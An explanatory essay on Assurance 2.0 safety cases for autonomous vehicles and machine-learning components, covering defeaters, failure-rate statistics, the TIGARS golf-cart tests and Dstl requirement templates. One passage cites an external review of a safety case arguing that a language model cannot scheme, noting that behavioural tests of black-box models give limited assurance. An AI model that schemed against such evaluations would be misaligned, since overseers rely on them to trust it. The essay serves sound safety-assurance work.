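# Assurance 2.0 safety cases for autonomous vehicles and machine-learning systems

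## Assurance cases, indefeasible confidence and what machine learning changes

An assurance case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. A safety case is an assurance case in which that property is safety. The UK Ministry of Defence wants a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) takes that phrase as its starting point. Developers write the case to show why they believe the system is safe. Assessors then decide whether to accept it, normally without redoing the developers' work.

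Engineers began to require an explicit argument in the 1970s, and in the 1990s they started to lay it out as a tree of claims supported by evidence. Assurance 2.0 is a stricter form of that practice, developed by Robin Bloomfield, of City, University of London and the safety consultancy Adelard, and John Rushby, of the Californian research institute SRI International. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) argued in their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0*, that more rigour would make assurance easier, because people would have fewer ways to build an argument and doubts would be harder to overlook.

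Assurance 2.0 was designed mainly for conventional systems, such as aircraft flight control and nuclear plants. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assume that developers follow rational design principles and understand nearly completely how their system works. That assumption fails for a learned component, because its behaviour comes from training on data and not from a written specification. Most published work applying the method to such components consists of templates, fragments and reviews, rather than complete cases that a regulator has accepted.

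### Claims, evidence and the five kinds of step

A claim is a precise statement about the system or its surroundings. Evidence is an observation, measurement or experiment, such as a test campaign or a review of the requirements. The argument connects the evidence to one top claim through a hierarchy of smaller claims, and every step has a written justification for why the parent claim follows from what is below it. A branch may end in evidence, an openly marked assumption, a separate assurance case, or a doubt that the developers have knowingly accepted.

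Older methods let a step take any shape. Assurance 2.0 allows five, called argument blocks:

- Concretion gives a vague claim a more precise definition, as when "fast enough" becomes "within 200 milliseconds".
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another that guarantees it. A claim about a design may become a claim about the code that implements it.
- Decomposition divides a claim into parts, for example one for each component or one for each hazard.
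- Calculation computes or proves a value from other values, such as a stopping distance from speed and braking force.
- Evidence incorporation ties a claim directly to a test, review or analysis.

Concretion steps usually sit near the top of a case, substitution steps below them bring the claims closer to the real system, and evidence comes at the bottom. Decomposition and calculation steps can appear anywhere.

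Most blocks also need a side claim, which is a supporting statement that makes the step valid. Logically it is one more subclaim:

(side claim AND all subclaims) IMPLIES parent claim

An aeroplane is not safe just because its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe, as Rushby points out. A system whose three subsystems take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds will meet a 10-millisecond deadline provided the mechanism connecting them takes at most 1 millisecond, and that condition belongs in the side claim. When developers split a safety claim over hazards, the side claim has to be that they have found all the hazards and considered them in combination. In many older cases the subclaims only had to suggest the parent claim strongly. Bloomfield and Rushby want them to entail it, and where a team cannot manage that, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says to flag the step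 and treat it with special care.

Evidence must first support a claim about something measured, and a second step must connect that to a claim about something useful, because what someone measured is seldom what the case requires. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with the US Army Air Force, which counted bullet holes in planes returning from combat during the Second World War and found 1.73 per square foot on the fuselage and 1.11 on the engines. The fuselage did have more holes per square foot, but it was wrong to conclude that armour would help most there, because the sample left out every plane that an engine hit had brought down. The same mistake is easy to make with a test set of road scenes.

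Assurance 2.0 packages reasoning that recurs across cases as a theory, a self-contained argument for a particular assurance technique that many cases can apply. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) borrow an example from Michael Holloway's tutorial on assurance cases, in which a father must decide whether his son's friend Tim may drive the boys to a game. Holloway's case rests on four points: Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accident, has a reputation for driving safely, and has no current circumstances in his life that would make him drive worse than usual. Bloomfield and Rushby would have specialists justify the choice of these four points once, in a theory of young men's driving, so that the case about Tim would only have to show that the theory applies to him.

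### Defeaters and the indefeasibility standard

A defeater is a recorded doubt about a claim, a step in the argument or a piece of evidence. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, the team may have run too few tests, or run them on an older version of the software. A rebutting defeater, such as a failed test, gives reason to think the claim is false.

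Once someone attaches a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported until the team deals with it. If investigation shows the doubt to be mistaken, the defeater stays in the file as commentary for anyone who later has the same doubt. If the doubt is right, the team must change the argument, and possibly the system, or accept the doubt as residual and give reasons. Bloomfield and Rushby allow this acceptance only where the risk (the chance of having misjudged the doubt, combined with the worst consequence) falls below a threshold of concern. They also require teams to consider the number of residual doubts, because ten small ones left over from an automated code analysis might be tolerable where a hundred would not.

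Bloomfield and Rushby say that a team must keep removing doubts until its justification is indefeasible. This means that the team has considered and countered credible doubts so thoroughly that it is confident no remaining doubt could change the decision.

The term "indefeasible" comes from epistemology, the study of knowledge. Rushby explains it with Bertrand Russell's stopped clock. Alice sees a clock reading two and believes it is two o'clock. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, yet few people would say she knows the time. An engineer would say her justification is flawed because she never considered that the clock might be faulty.

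Indefeasibility is a lower bar than certainty, which would require knowing the truth, and Rushby concedes that only an omniscient being knows that. In Assurance 2.0, the premises and the conclusion are plausible, not certain. An indefeasible case can contain doubts, provided that someone has found and examined each one and consciously decided what to do about it, and the case could still turn out to be wrong. A case is not indefeasible if people have overlooked or ignored a credible doubt.

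The obvious objection is that nobody can be sure of having thought of everything. Rushby replies that although a team cannot prove that its list of hazards is complete, it can state completeness as a side claim and offer evidence that people can assess: the method of hazard analysis, how diligently the team applied it, and how well it has worked before. He insists that this is not a trick, because looser arguments have no criterion for how large a gap they may leave. That seems right, but it only moves the doubt to the hazard analysis, and the reply is only as strong as that analysis's track record. Bloomfield and Rushby say elsewhere that there may be little relevant experience to draw on for systems that do new things in difficult surroundings.

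Rushby also distinguishes two ways evidence can fall short. All testing is incomplete, and he calls this "graduated" defeat, which a team can manage by testing more or adding another kind of evidence. More of the same tests would not help with "noetic" defeat, which means that something is wrong with the whole basis of the evidence, for example because the tested software is not the software in the vehicle.

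Because the standard is so demanding, Bloomfield and Rushby look at confidence from four sides:

- For logical soundness, assessors check that every step follows and that every premise has a strong enough justification.
- For probabilistic assessment, which comes only after a case has passed as sound, they estimate how strong the confidence is.
- In dialectical examination, developers and reviewers hunt for defeaters and record what became of each.
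- For residual risk, they judge whether the doubts that remain are small enough, singly and together, to accept.

Probability is the least settled of the four. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in a case and got implausible results from every one. Bloomfield and Rushby originally offered two simple calculations, one that multiplied the confidence in each part and one that added up the doubts. Oddly, deleting a branch of the argument raised confidence in the top claim under both. In August 2025 they added a note that they no longer recommend either for general use, having developed methods that account for why the subclaims support their parent claim.

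### An illustration: "the pedestrian detector is safe"

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A small shuttle drives on city streets at up to 30 kilometres per hour, and a learned detector picks out pedestrians in its camera images. The team starts from the claim "the pedestrian detector is safe". No test could confirm or refute that, so a concretion step replaces it:

*In dry weather, in daylight or under working street lights, the detector misses no more than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians who are within 40 metres and in clear view for at least one second.*

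The new claim has a range, a lighting condition and a miss rate. It also says less than the old one, and the side claim has to make up the difference:

*A detector that meets these limits does everything that the shuttle's safety argument relies on it to do.*

Part of this is easy to support. At 30 kilometres per hour the shuttle covers about 8 metres in a second. With one second to react and firm braking it stops in roughly 15 metres, so a range of 40 metres leaves room to spare. Then a reviewer attaches a defeater:

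*A child who runs out from behind a parked van may be in view for less than a second before the shuttle reaches her.*

This is an undercutting defeater. The detector could miss no more than 1 pedestrian in 1,000, as claimed, and the shuttle could still hit the child, because the claim doesn't cover her. A log with nine misses among 2,000 pedestrians would be a rebutting defeater, because it would contradict the claimed rate. The team can hardly accept the child as a residual doubt. It could make the shuttle crawl past parked vehicles or use a separate emergency brake for the short-notice cases. Either would change the system as well as the safety case.

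Suppose the team settles that and turns to evidence. If about 3,000 independent encounters pass without a miss, standard statistics gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. Whether those encounters support the claim as written is another matter. Bloomfield and Rushby weigh evidence with what they call confirmation measures, one of which comes from the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good:

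weight of evidence = log [ P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false) ]

If all 3,000 encounters took place at noon, a clean record would be almost as likely if the detector failed under street lights as if it worked. The ratio is then close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0, and the tests provide almost no evidence about half of the claim.

The invented miss rate is also ambitious by the standards of the first templates for such cases. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) gave, as a plausible claim for the technology of the time, that a tracking system identifies 80% of pedestrians who are visible for at least one second, and so misses one in five.

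### Why learned components strain the method

In conventional engineering, a team shows in turn that the requirements deal with the hazards, that the specification meets the requirements, and that the implementation meets the specification. A pedestrian detector has no full specification to check against, because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels are a person. Developers therefore train a network on examples instead.

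Reading the network, which consists of millions or billions of numerical weights, does not fill the gap. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe the hope that a system which works on its training examples will work on all similar ones, but they know of no strong method that guarantees this. In the June 2025 revision of the report, they acknowledged progress in linking learned concepts to clusters of artificial neurons, but judged it still some way from the understanding that assurance needs. This matters because an assurance case sets out the reasons why a system is safe, and Bloomfield and Rushby stress that it cannot create those reasons, which must already exist in the design.

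That leaves testing, which would take impractically long. Aviation rules imply that an airliner should fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only about 50%. To support a rate of one in a billion hours, testers would need about a billion hours of operation, which would take 115,000 years with one system and more than a century with a thousand copies running in parallel.

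Airliners do get certified, and the reason is that engineers know a good deal before testing starts. Rushby gives the relationship, which comes from work by Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo. Let *p* be the probability that the system has no faults at all, and *f* the probability that it fails on any one use if it does have faults. Then:

P(no failure in *n* uses) = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ

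The second term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but the first is constant. If careful design and analysis justify a *p* of 0.9, the chance of a failure-free lifetime is therefore at least 0.9, however long the lifetime. With prior confidence of that order, a period of failure-free operation also supports a prediction for a period about ten times as long. Regulators can approve the first year of a small fleet based on 10,000 hours of tests, then use that year's record to support approval for the next.

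Assessors cannot have the prior confidence in a learned detector that lets them infer very low failure rates for airliners from feasible tests. A detector that everyone expects to miss one pedestrian in 1,000 certainly has faults, so *p* is zero and only the shrinking term remains. Its chance of getting through 1,000 pedestrians without a miss is about 37%. A miss does not necessarily cause a collision, and much depends on how the rest of the vehicle responds.

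Road vehicles may need rates nearly as low. The United States has a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles driven. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public might want self-driving cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, though this is a guess about public opinion, not a regulation. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, as saying that a tenfold improvement would be nowhere near good enough. Even a tenfold improvement would mean about one fatal accident per billion miles, a rate far too low to demonstrate by testing alone before launch.

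Testing can establish modest failure rates, around one failure in 1,000 uses, but only under conditions that are hard to meet. Testers must draw their cases at random from the operational profile, meaning the probabilities with which different inputs occur in actual use. They also need a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones, and future conditions must resemble past ones.

Developers can make the last condition easier to meet by restricting where the system operates. An operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road types, weather and speeds, in which a system is meant to work. Motorway driving is simpler than city driving, but a car whose safety case covers only motorways must hand over control or stop when it leaves them. The safety case therefore needs a further claim, that the car can recognise reliably enough when it has left the domain.

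Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to train and test a component and the inputs it receives in use. It can happen without the vehicle leaving its domain. Dry city streets by day are the same domain in July and in January, but a detector trained and tested only on summer footage will encounter people in hoods and long coats for the first time in winter. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that if a kind of object is missing from the training data, several sensors may all fail to identify it, and fail consistently, so comparing them would not reveal the error. In Rushby's terms, distribution shift looks closer to noetic than to graduated defeat, because another 100,000 tests on summer footage would not reduce the doubt.

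### Guarding the learned part or vouching for it

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two responses. On the dependability view, engineers trust the learned parts as little as possible and surround them with guards, which check a component's inputs, state or outputs during operation and trigger a safe response. The case for safety then rests on the guards, which engineers can build and verify conventionally if they are simple. Engineers have long used guards in the same way for bought-in software of uncertain origin. On the trustworthiness view, developers seek assurance of the learned parts themselves through careful training, fine-tuning, built-in restrictions and automated examination.

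The dependability view works almost perfectly for some systems. A neural network can fly a drone without restriction as long as a conventional navigation system can detect when the drone is leaving its permitted airspace and take over the controls. Cars are harder because a guard that stops a car from hitting people must detect where the people are, and the best way to do that is with learned perception, which the guard was supposed to make unnecessary. Engineers can fall back on radar and emergency braking, which they may be able to assure conventionally, but such a guard covers only some hazards and intervenes abruptly. More sophisticated perception could detect hazards earlier and allow smoother responses. This is the best argument for putting some trust in learned components, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that cars need both approaches.

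They therefore treat the two views as ends of a spectrum, depending on how much credit a case takes for the quality of its learned parts. They are close to the dependability end themselves, and complain that people at the other end often fail to assess realistically what harm a system could do and how much confidence is needed that it will not. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that behavioural tests of a black-box large language model cannot by themselves give the assurance that a high-stakes deployment needs. This is not independent support, since Bloomfield is a co-author and the passage cites his report with Rushby. Even so, the arithmetic means that anyone who claims a very low failure rate for a learned component has to explain where the prior confidence comes from.

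For the shuttle, the choice determines how heavily the safety case relies on the detector's miss rate of 1 in 1,000. If a conventionally built brake can stop the vehicle for anything solid in its path, the miss rate mainly affects how often passengers are thrown forward. Without such a brake, the miss rate is a large part of the safety case, and the team must defend it against every doubt about the data, the training and the streets.

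## An experimental road vehicle: turning "safe" into requirements

TIGARS was a British and Japanese research project that applied an early form of Assurance 2.0 to an experimental self-driving vehicle. Its name comes from the title of its technical notes, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020). Adelard led the project with Nagoya University, Kanagawa University, the company Witz and City, University of London. According to Adelard's *TIGARS* web page, the funders were the UK Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure and the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a partnership between the Lloyd's Register Foundation and the University of York.

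The vehicle was a Yamaha golf cart that the team had modified to work as a taxi on private property. In Part 2 of the notes, Bloomfield and colleagues say it had a stereo camera, a lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and YOLO, an off-the-shelf neural network that detects people, vehicles and other objects in images. The control software set the cart's speed according to the type and distance of the object in front.

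The team outlined a safety case for the cart but did not write a complete one. The outline covered three questions: how much trust the vehicle needed, whether it deserved that trust on entering service, and whether it would continue to deserve it. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance*, explain that the team worked down from the top claims to the evidence those claims would need, and up from the available techniques to the claims each technique could support. This showed the team the gaps between what the claims needed and what the techniques could support.

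The most basic gap concerned requirements. Developers typically begin with a platform for trying out technology and decide later what product it will become. Until they decide, nobody can judge how much trust the vehicle needs. A cart that carries guests around a private estate could use the same detector as a fleet that a whole city relies on, but the fleet would need much stronger evidence and much better protection against attack. Developers could work out these requirements as they go, which would suit how many of them work, but Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this might produce a vehicle that does not scale or that nobody can deploy.

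A company could try to demonstrate a vehicle's safety by driving it on the road, an approach the 2019 article calls "drive to safety" and judges unlikely to succeed by itself, especially when security threats are considered. It would take impractically long, and the driving record would provide little evidence about attacks that nobody has tried yet. Bloomfield and colleagues also raise an ethical objection in the TIGARS notes: public trials put passengers and bystanders at risk, so developers need some reasonable assurance of safety before the trials begin. Driving experience can still support a safety argument, but the argument must already rest on something else as well.

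### What the tests and the code analysis found

The team tested the cart in two ways early in its development. In a simulator called ViViD, the control software drove along a virtual road. In a test room, the real cart ran on rollers while the testers put printed panels of people and cars in front of it.

One panel showed the back of a car surrounded by blank white space, and YOLO often classified the whole panel as a bed. It also classified some laboratory equipment as a fridge. The testers thought the most likely reason was that YOLO had been trained on images with different surroundings. They suggested printing a road behind the car, or removing "bed" from the possible labels, since YOLO's second choice was often "car". Printing a road would make the test more realistic but would not improve the cart.

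A second finding, more important for the safety case, was that the cart sometimes braked for objects at a safe distance. Its distance readings fluctuated between camera frames, so it could judge a stationary object at a fixed distance to be too close. A single brake command brought the cart to a complete stop before it could accelerate again. The documentation did not mention this behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues treated it as a defect in the resilience specification and proposed that the cart should brake only after several consecutive signals. This new requirement came to light only because someone put the actual cart on rollers. It also needs to specify the number of signals, because each extra one delays braking for a real obstacle.

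Neither the low detection rate nor the unwanted stops had appeared in ViViD, but the simulator had other problems. It processed only about 57 seconds of driving per minute, so the delay accumulated, and its timing varied so much that the testers could not repeat a test exactly. Many of the problems in both settings were unrelated to machine learning, but they still weakened the evidence because even a test with the expected result was hard to trust.

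Heidy Khlaaf and Philippa Ryan of Adelard checked the software with static analysis, which examines source code without running it. They ran an industrial tool, Polyspace Bug Finder, on YOLO's C and C++ code. Bloomfield and colleagues report in Part 1 that the tool found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero in the training code, and many places where the program released memory without checking that this was valid. That last fault could load incorrect but plausible weights into the network. The cart would then run a different network from the one the developers had tested, with no obvious sign of the change. In a demonstration program for live video, two processes could also use the same image at once, which might corrupt it and make the detector miss something.

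These are potential faults in the code. Khlaaf and Ryan did not show that any of them had made the cart misbehave, and had not yet traced which functions each one affected. They did establish that conventional tools can improve the software around a neural network, but not the large amount of machine-learning software written in Python, for which they found hardly any suitable analysis at the time.

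Conventional tools also cannot establish that the network recognises the right things. Researchers had tried to prove mathematically a property called pointwise robustness. A classifier *f* is robust at an input *x* if small changes to *x* never change the answer:

*f*(*y*) = *f*(*x*) for every *y* within distance η of *x*

Khlaaf and Ryan doubted that this would help a safety case. Nobody could say what η ought to be, and two images at the same mathematical distance from a photograph can look very different to a person. The proof also covers only the chosen inputs, and the car will encounter others on the road. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can just cover the sign. Khlaaf and Ryan could not find a claim in the safety case that the property would support. More general proofs are possible where a full specification exists, but a camera-based detector has none. A neural network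 that imitated an aircraft collision-avoidance table did have one, and they thought that some route-planning software might also qualify.

The project also found that retraining a network can introduce new errors even when it improves overall accuracy. In an experiment on computer network traffic, retraining raised a classifier's accuracy from 97.7% to 99%. But in a test of 170,603 items, the retrained classifier got 784 wrong that it had previously got right. Bloomfield and colleagues call these "regression faults". For a vehicle, which items changed may matter more than the average accuracy. If the camera had been compensating for a particular weakness in the lidar, retraining could remove that protection even as overall accuracy rose.

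### From a property to a set of requirements

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) commissioned Adelard to turn this kind of analysis into reusable arguments. The resulting 135-page set of safety case templates, from February 2021, is the source of the pedestrian-tracking figure quoted earlier. Bloomfield and colleagues wrote it with two systems in mind, a surveillance drone and a driverless vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass, and left out autonomous weapons. The templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, a learned sensor, a monitor and later changes to the system.

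Adelard published an interim version of the work for comment before finishing it, and held two workshops to look for defeaters, one on requirements in June 2020 and one on sensors and monitors in July. Participants included people from the Ministry of Defence and Dstl, and outside experts from the United States and Germany. A workshop can find doubts about an argument but cannot show that the argument works for a real vehicle. Bloomfield and colleagues named that demonstration as their next step.

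The vehicle-level argument starts with the claim that the system is acceptably safe. Three things have to hold: the requirements capture all the necessary safety behaviour, the vehicle meets them when it enters service, and it continues to meet them afterwards. The step from safety to requirements is a substitution, and the templates use the same pattern for any property:

- Original claim: the system has property P.
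- New claim: the system meets requirements R.
- Side claim: R is well defined, complete and valid, so that meeting R amounts to having P.

As with the shuttle's detector, engineers can test the new claim, but it is useful only if the side claim is true. Meeting every requirement on a bad list would not make a vehicle safer. Bloomfield and colleagues define "acceptably safe" partly as having met the safety requirements well enough for the responsible people to sign them off. That definition could make the step look true by definition, but the side claim prevents this because someone has to show separately that these are the right requirements.

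They divide the side claim into its three parts, since a list can have any one of these qualities without the others.

Well-defined requirements are, among other things, unambiguous, consistent, feasible and verifiable. The main evidence that requirements meet these criteria is a review by suitably qualified and experienced people. Requirements for learned components are harder to define well because, without a full specification, they tend to stay informal, such as "always yield to traffic on the left". Even a precise requirement may be impossible to verify with complete certainty, so the templates recommend stating a threshold of acceptable performance. Choosing that threshold takes expertise in both risk and machine learning.

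Complete requirements address every applicable safety issue, from deployment to maintenance and disposal. The argument for completeness has three branches. The first is that the requirements cover the hazards specific to the system. A team can support this with a matrix linking each known hazard to the requirements that address it. The second branch concerns safety law, policy and standards, and the third concerns wider rules that may affect safety, such as limits on storing personal data.

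Valid requirements, if met, reduce the risk to a tolerable level and make it "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this British principle, a team must adopt any further control that is practicable, even if the risk is already tolerable. Validity depends on assumptions about people. If the team assumes that pedestrians always use crossings, for example, its requirements could be clear and consistent but still leave the vehicle dangerous.

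The same three tests apply one level down, to the learned component. Bloomfield and colleagues treat the training data as the source of most of the component's detailed requirements. The network learns what to do from the data, much as an automatic code generator works from a design model. For these requirements, "well defined" means that the labels are correct and consistent. For instance, the box drawn around each car should enclose the whole car without a wide margin. They also require the data to be representative, because no set of examples can include every situation.

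The analogy is imperfect because a design model specifies what the generated code should do in every case it covers, while a data set can meet every quality criterion and still leave the behaviour between its examples unspecified.

### Analysing the hazards

The first branch of the completeness argument depends on a hazard analysis, which has its own template. The template contains six claims, three about the analysis's inputs and three about its outputs.

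On the input side, the team has to show that it has adequate criteria for judging risk, an appropriate process and competent people. Risk criteria are usually set out in a table that combines likelihood with severity. A failure might count as "remote" if its likelihood is 1 in 100,000 over a year. Developers of a detector instead measure something like the share of objects it missed in a set of test images. To convert between the two, they must decide which misses are dangerous and how often the vehicle will face those situations. Severity scales commonly treat people who work with the equipment differently from the public, and with no driver on board, it is less obvious who belongs in which group.

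The process can combine simulation with experience from similar projects, checklists and structured walkthroughs. A team that relies on simulation must also justify the simulator and its configuration. Old checklists need adapting because a driverless vehicle may expose fewer people to physical hazards but has nobody at the wheel to intervene when its functions go wrong.

The output claims are that the team has identified all relevant hazardous scenarios, all credible causes and all potential controls. For road vehicles, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest assessing the first claim by checking that the description of the operational design domain is valid and complete, then analysing how the vehicle's intended functions could cause harm within it. Because the second claim covers only credible causes, the team can leave out some very unusual ones if it justifies doing so. Controls range from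 removing a cause to limiting the harm, and each later needs a judgement about whether it is practicable. Several controls that would be routine elsewhere depend on a human operator.

In the requirements argument, the scenarios and causes found by the analysis support the claim that the requirements are complete, and its controls support the claim that they are valid. Missing a hazard weakens both claims.

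### The recorded doubts and the answers to them

Bloomfield and colleagues list 18 defeaters for the requirements template and 10 for the hazard-analysis template, each with possible answers. The table gives the main ones.

| Doubt | Claim it affects | Proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers may be unable to trace a requirement into a learned component | Requirements are well defined | Test more, and test again after each change |
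| Test cases may be hard to derive from the requirements | Well defined; valid | Review the cases, add more, and test at several levels from single modules to field trials |
| Numerical performance requirements may be wrong | Well defined; valid | Use conservative figures and have machine-learning experts help relate them to risk |
| The team may find no established standards | Complete | Follow available good practice, justify departures from it, and deploy in a limited way first |
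| Nobody can identify every hazardous event | Complete | Use simulation to look for possible accident sequences |
| The team may find no practicable design control for the learned component | Valid | Add guards or operator controls, limit deployment, or do not deploy |
| Hazards may vary from place to place | Analysis covers all scenarios | Define the permitted environment strictly and repeat the review before entering a new one |
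| The likelihood of a machine-learning failure is hard to quantify | Analysis covers all causes | Assume the worst case where necessary, and gain experience in a limited deployment |
| Simulation tools may be unreliable | Several | Review and benchmark their results, and improve the tools |
| Completeness of the hazard analysis is hard to justify | Several | Involve a wide range of experts and use simulation |

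Some of these answers are weaker than others. Simulation is supposed to help with two of the doubts about completeness, but its unreliability is itself a doubt. The golf cart shows why this doubt is serious, because ViViD had not revealed that one mistaken signal would stop the cart. A simulator can find new combinations of the things its designers put into it, but it is much less likely to reveal something they did not know about the vehicle or the road.

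Limited deployment is all or part of the proposed answer to seven of the 28 defeaters. This is sensible but also a partial concession, because the vehicle enters service with the doubt still open. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise that the team would then have to justify the extra risk during that early period. They also observe that every defeater about requirements fitted somewhere in the existing case, and take this as some assurance that its structure is sound. The fit suggests that the structure is broad, but it is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, since people who share a profession may well overlook the same things.

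The doubt about tracing requirements shows how a defeater changes the argument. At first, the claim that the requirements are well defined rests on the expert review. Bloomfield and colleagues then attach three defeaters to it: that nobody can clearly trace requirements into the learned component, that deciding which requirements belong to it may be hard, and that test cases may be hard to derive.

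An engineer can point to the lines of code that implement a requirement in ordinary software, but not to the part of a neural network that handles, say, pedestrians in long coats. The engineer can point to training images and test results for the network, but this evidence covers only the particular pedestrians in them.

The revised argument replaces the defeaters with ordinary claims that have their own evidence. One answer to the tracing defeater is to link more tests and simulations to the requirement and show that the vehicle passes them. The other is to rewrite the requirement to state more clearly which cases the component can and cannot detect. A claim that had rested on a review now also depends on test results and revised requirements.

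The second answer, narrowing the requirement, seems better, because more tests only add examples and the doubt was about everything between the examples. A narrower requirement reduces what the team has to show, but it also reduces what the vehicle may do. The team may have to restrict where the vehicle drives or add a guard, and the people who accept the risk and those who use the vehicle need to know about the restriction. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that a team may only be able to reduce such a doubt, not remove it. In the later terms of Assurance 2.0, what is left is a residual doubt. They also recognize that someone could question the competence of the reviewers who found the doubts, but they advise against pursuing every such question, so that the argument doesn't grow out of proportion.

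### Can requirements be complete for an open road?

Completeness is the weakest part of the side claim. Bloomfield and colleagues say that nobody can claim it with absolute assurance except in trivial cases. Their matrix can show that every known hazard has a requirement, but not that the list of hazards is complete. For that, the team can offer only indirect evidence of the kind Rushby describes, such as the skill of the people who made the list and the hazards met on earlier systems. The standards for autonomous systems were few and mostly unproven, so a team could comply with all of them and still not know whether they covered enough.

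A first list of requirements can miss a lot, as one of the TIGARS exercises showed. Yutaka Matsubara of Nagoya University and Bloomfield invented a simple delivery service in which a customer loads a package into a driverless vehicle and orders the delivery by phone. The service existed only on paper and did not include weather, cyclists or roadworks. Their initial specification had eight main points. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the pair added more than 20 further specifications after modelling the service and comparing it with an international standard on dependability. Even then, they could not show that the service met every requirement, partly because they had done only a preliminary hazard analysis.

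A longer list would help, but it would not remove the underlying difficulty, which *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) traces to two features of autonomous systems: their surroundings are complex, changing or only partly observable, and their goals are only partly defined. A person asked to drive from York to London decides the details on the way. The developers of a driverless car leave those decisions to a machine that lacks a person's understanding of the situation, so a complete set of requirements would have to include everything a human driver works out without being told.

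Completeness can also conflict with precision. A requirement to limit the risk of injury to bystanders covers every kind of accident, but it gives testers nothing definite to measure. The invented shuttle's requirement to detect pedestrians in clear view within 40 metres is easy to measure, but it doesn't cover the child behind the van. Each step that makes a requirement easier to test can leave out some cases, and the safety argument then needs another requirement to cover them.

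The problem was still open in 2025. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) warn that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not apply well to machine learning. They want requirements that developers can use to build a learned component and that a team can show to be sufficient and valid.

Simon Burton proposes causal models as part of the answer. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, he recommends modelling the causes at work in both the environment and the system, so that engineers can make more rigorous statements about whether their requirements are complete and consistent. A structural causal model represents each condition as the result of its direct causes and some unexplained influence:

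condition = *f*(direct causes, unexplained influence)

In an invented example, a wet road lengthens the shuttle's stopping distance and also reflects low sunlight into its camera, so the detector picks up pedestrians later. The model then contains two routes from a wet road to a collision. A requirement to drive more slowly in the rain deals with the first, but the glare may persist after the rain stops. An engineer can follow each route in the model and check that some requirement blocks it, whereas an engineer working from a list of hazards might tick off "wet road" after dealing with only one route.

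*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, from the University of York, proposes a type of model that describes the conditions under which a system can operate safely and that a computer can check. Engineers are meant to trace hazards through the model and derive requirements from them. In *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025) use causal models to turn general knowledge about a problem into specific requirements for the data and the learned model. They demonstrated this on an industrial fault-detection system, a far more contained setting than a public road, and present it as a vision that still needs research.

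Causal models improve on a list because they make the assumptions explicit and let people check their consequences. But they can show that an analysis is complete only with respect to what the model includes. If nobody has thought of the reflection from a wet road, the model will omit it, and every check may still succeed. Burton accepts this limit and expects some uncertainty to remain because the environment and the system are so complex.

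Nobody can show that the requirements for an open road are complete in the full sense, but a team can show that they cover every hazard found by a stated method in a stated domain. Whether that is enough for an indefeasible case depends on what an overlooked hazard could do, since it is always credible that one has been missed. That doubt would change the decision to deploy if the vehicle might continue at full speed towards something unfamiliar. It matters much less if the vehicle has a conventional brake that stops it for any solid object, as the shuttle might. The golf cart had a simple protection of this kind, because its lidar could override the other controls when something came too close. In the test room, however, the lidar sometimes failed to detect an obstacle in the camera's blind spot, and according to the logs the cart should have stopped much earlier than it did.

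## A learned object detector: claims about data, training and trials

Some of a vehicle's requirements become requirements on its sensors. One of the templates that Bloomfield and colleagues wrote for Dstl covers a camera whose images go to a neural network, which locates and names the objects in them. The template is a generic argument that a team would have to complete for its own sensor. Its top claim is that the sensor has "property P", and the team would replace P with a requirement, such as that the invented shuttle's detector miss no more than 1 pedestrian in 1,000.

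### What the plausible claims leave out

Bloomfield and colleagues gave three examples of claims that they considered plausible for the learned sensors of 2021:

- A traffic-light detector correctly identifies 95% of traffic lights in Vitoria "with confidence 60%".
- A pedestrian tracker identifies 80% of pedestrians who are visible for at least one second.
- Adding a GPS guard reduces false detections of traffic lights by 80%.

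The traffic-light claim covers one Brazilian city. It depends on the vehicle driving itself only inside Vitoria and on its maps being up to date, and the case would need evidence for both. The 60% appears to be statistical confidence in the 95% figure, which would leave a 40% chance that the true figure is lower. The claim omits weather and lighting because the study behind it gave few details of the test conditions. If the detector misses a light that is marked on a good map, the vehicle can treat that light as red. The map then performs part of the task that the original claim assigned to the camera.

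The pedestrian claim, like the shuttle's, excludes anyone in view for less than a second. It is also weaker than it sounds. The tracker used as evidence followed 41% of pedestrians for most of their time in view and "mostly lost" 19%, meaning that it followed them for less than a fifth of their time in view. The claim's 80% therefore seems to include everyone else, even a pedestrian followed for only a quarter of the time.

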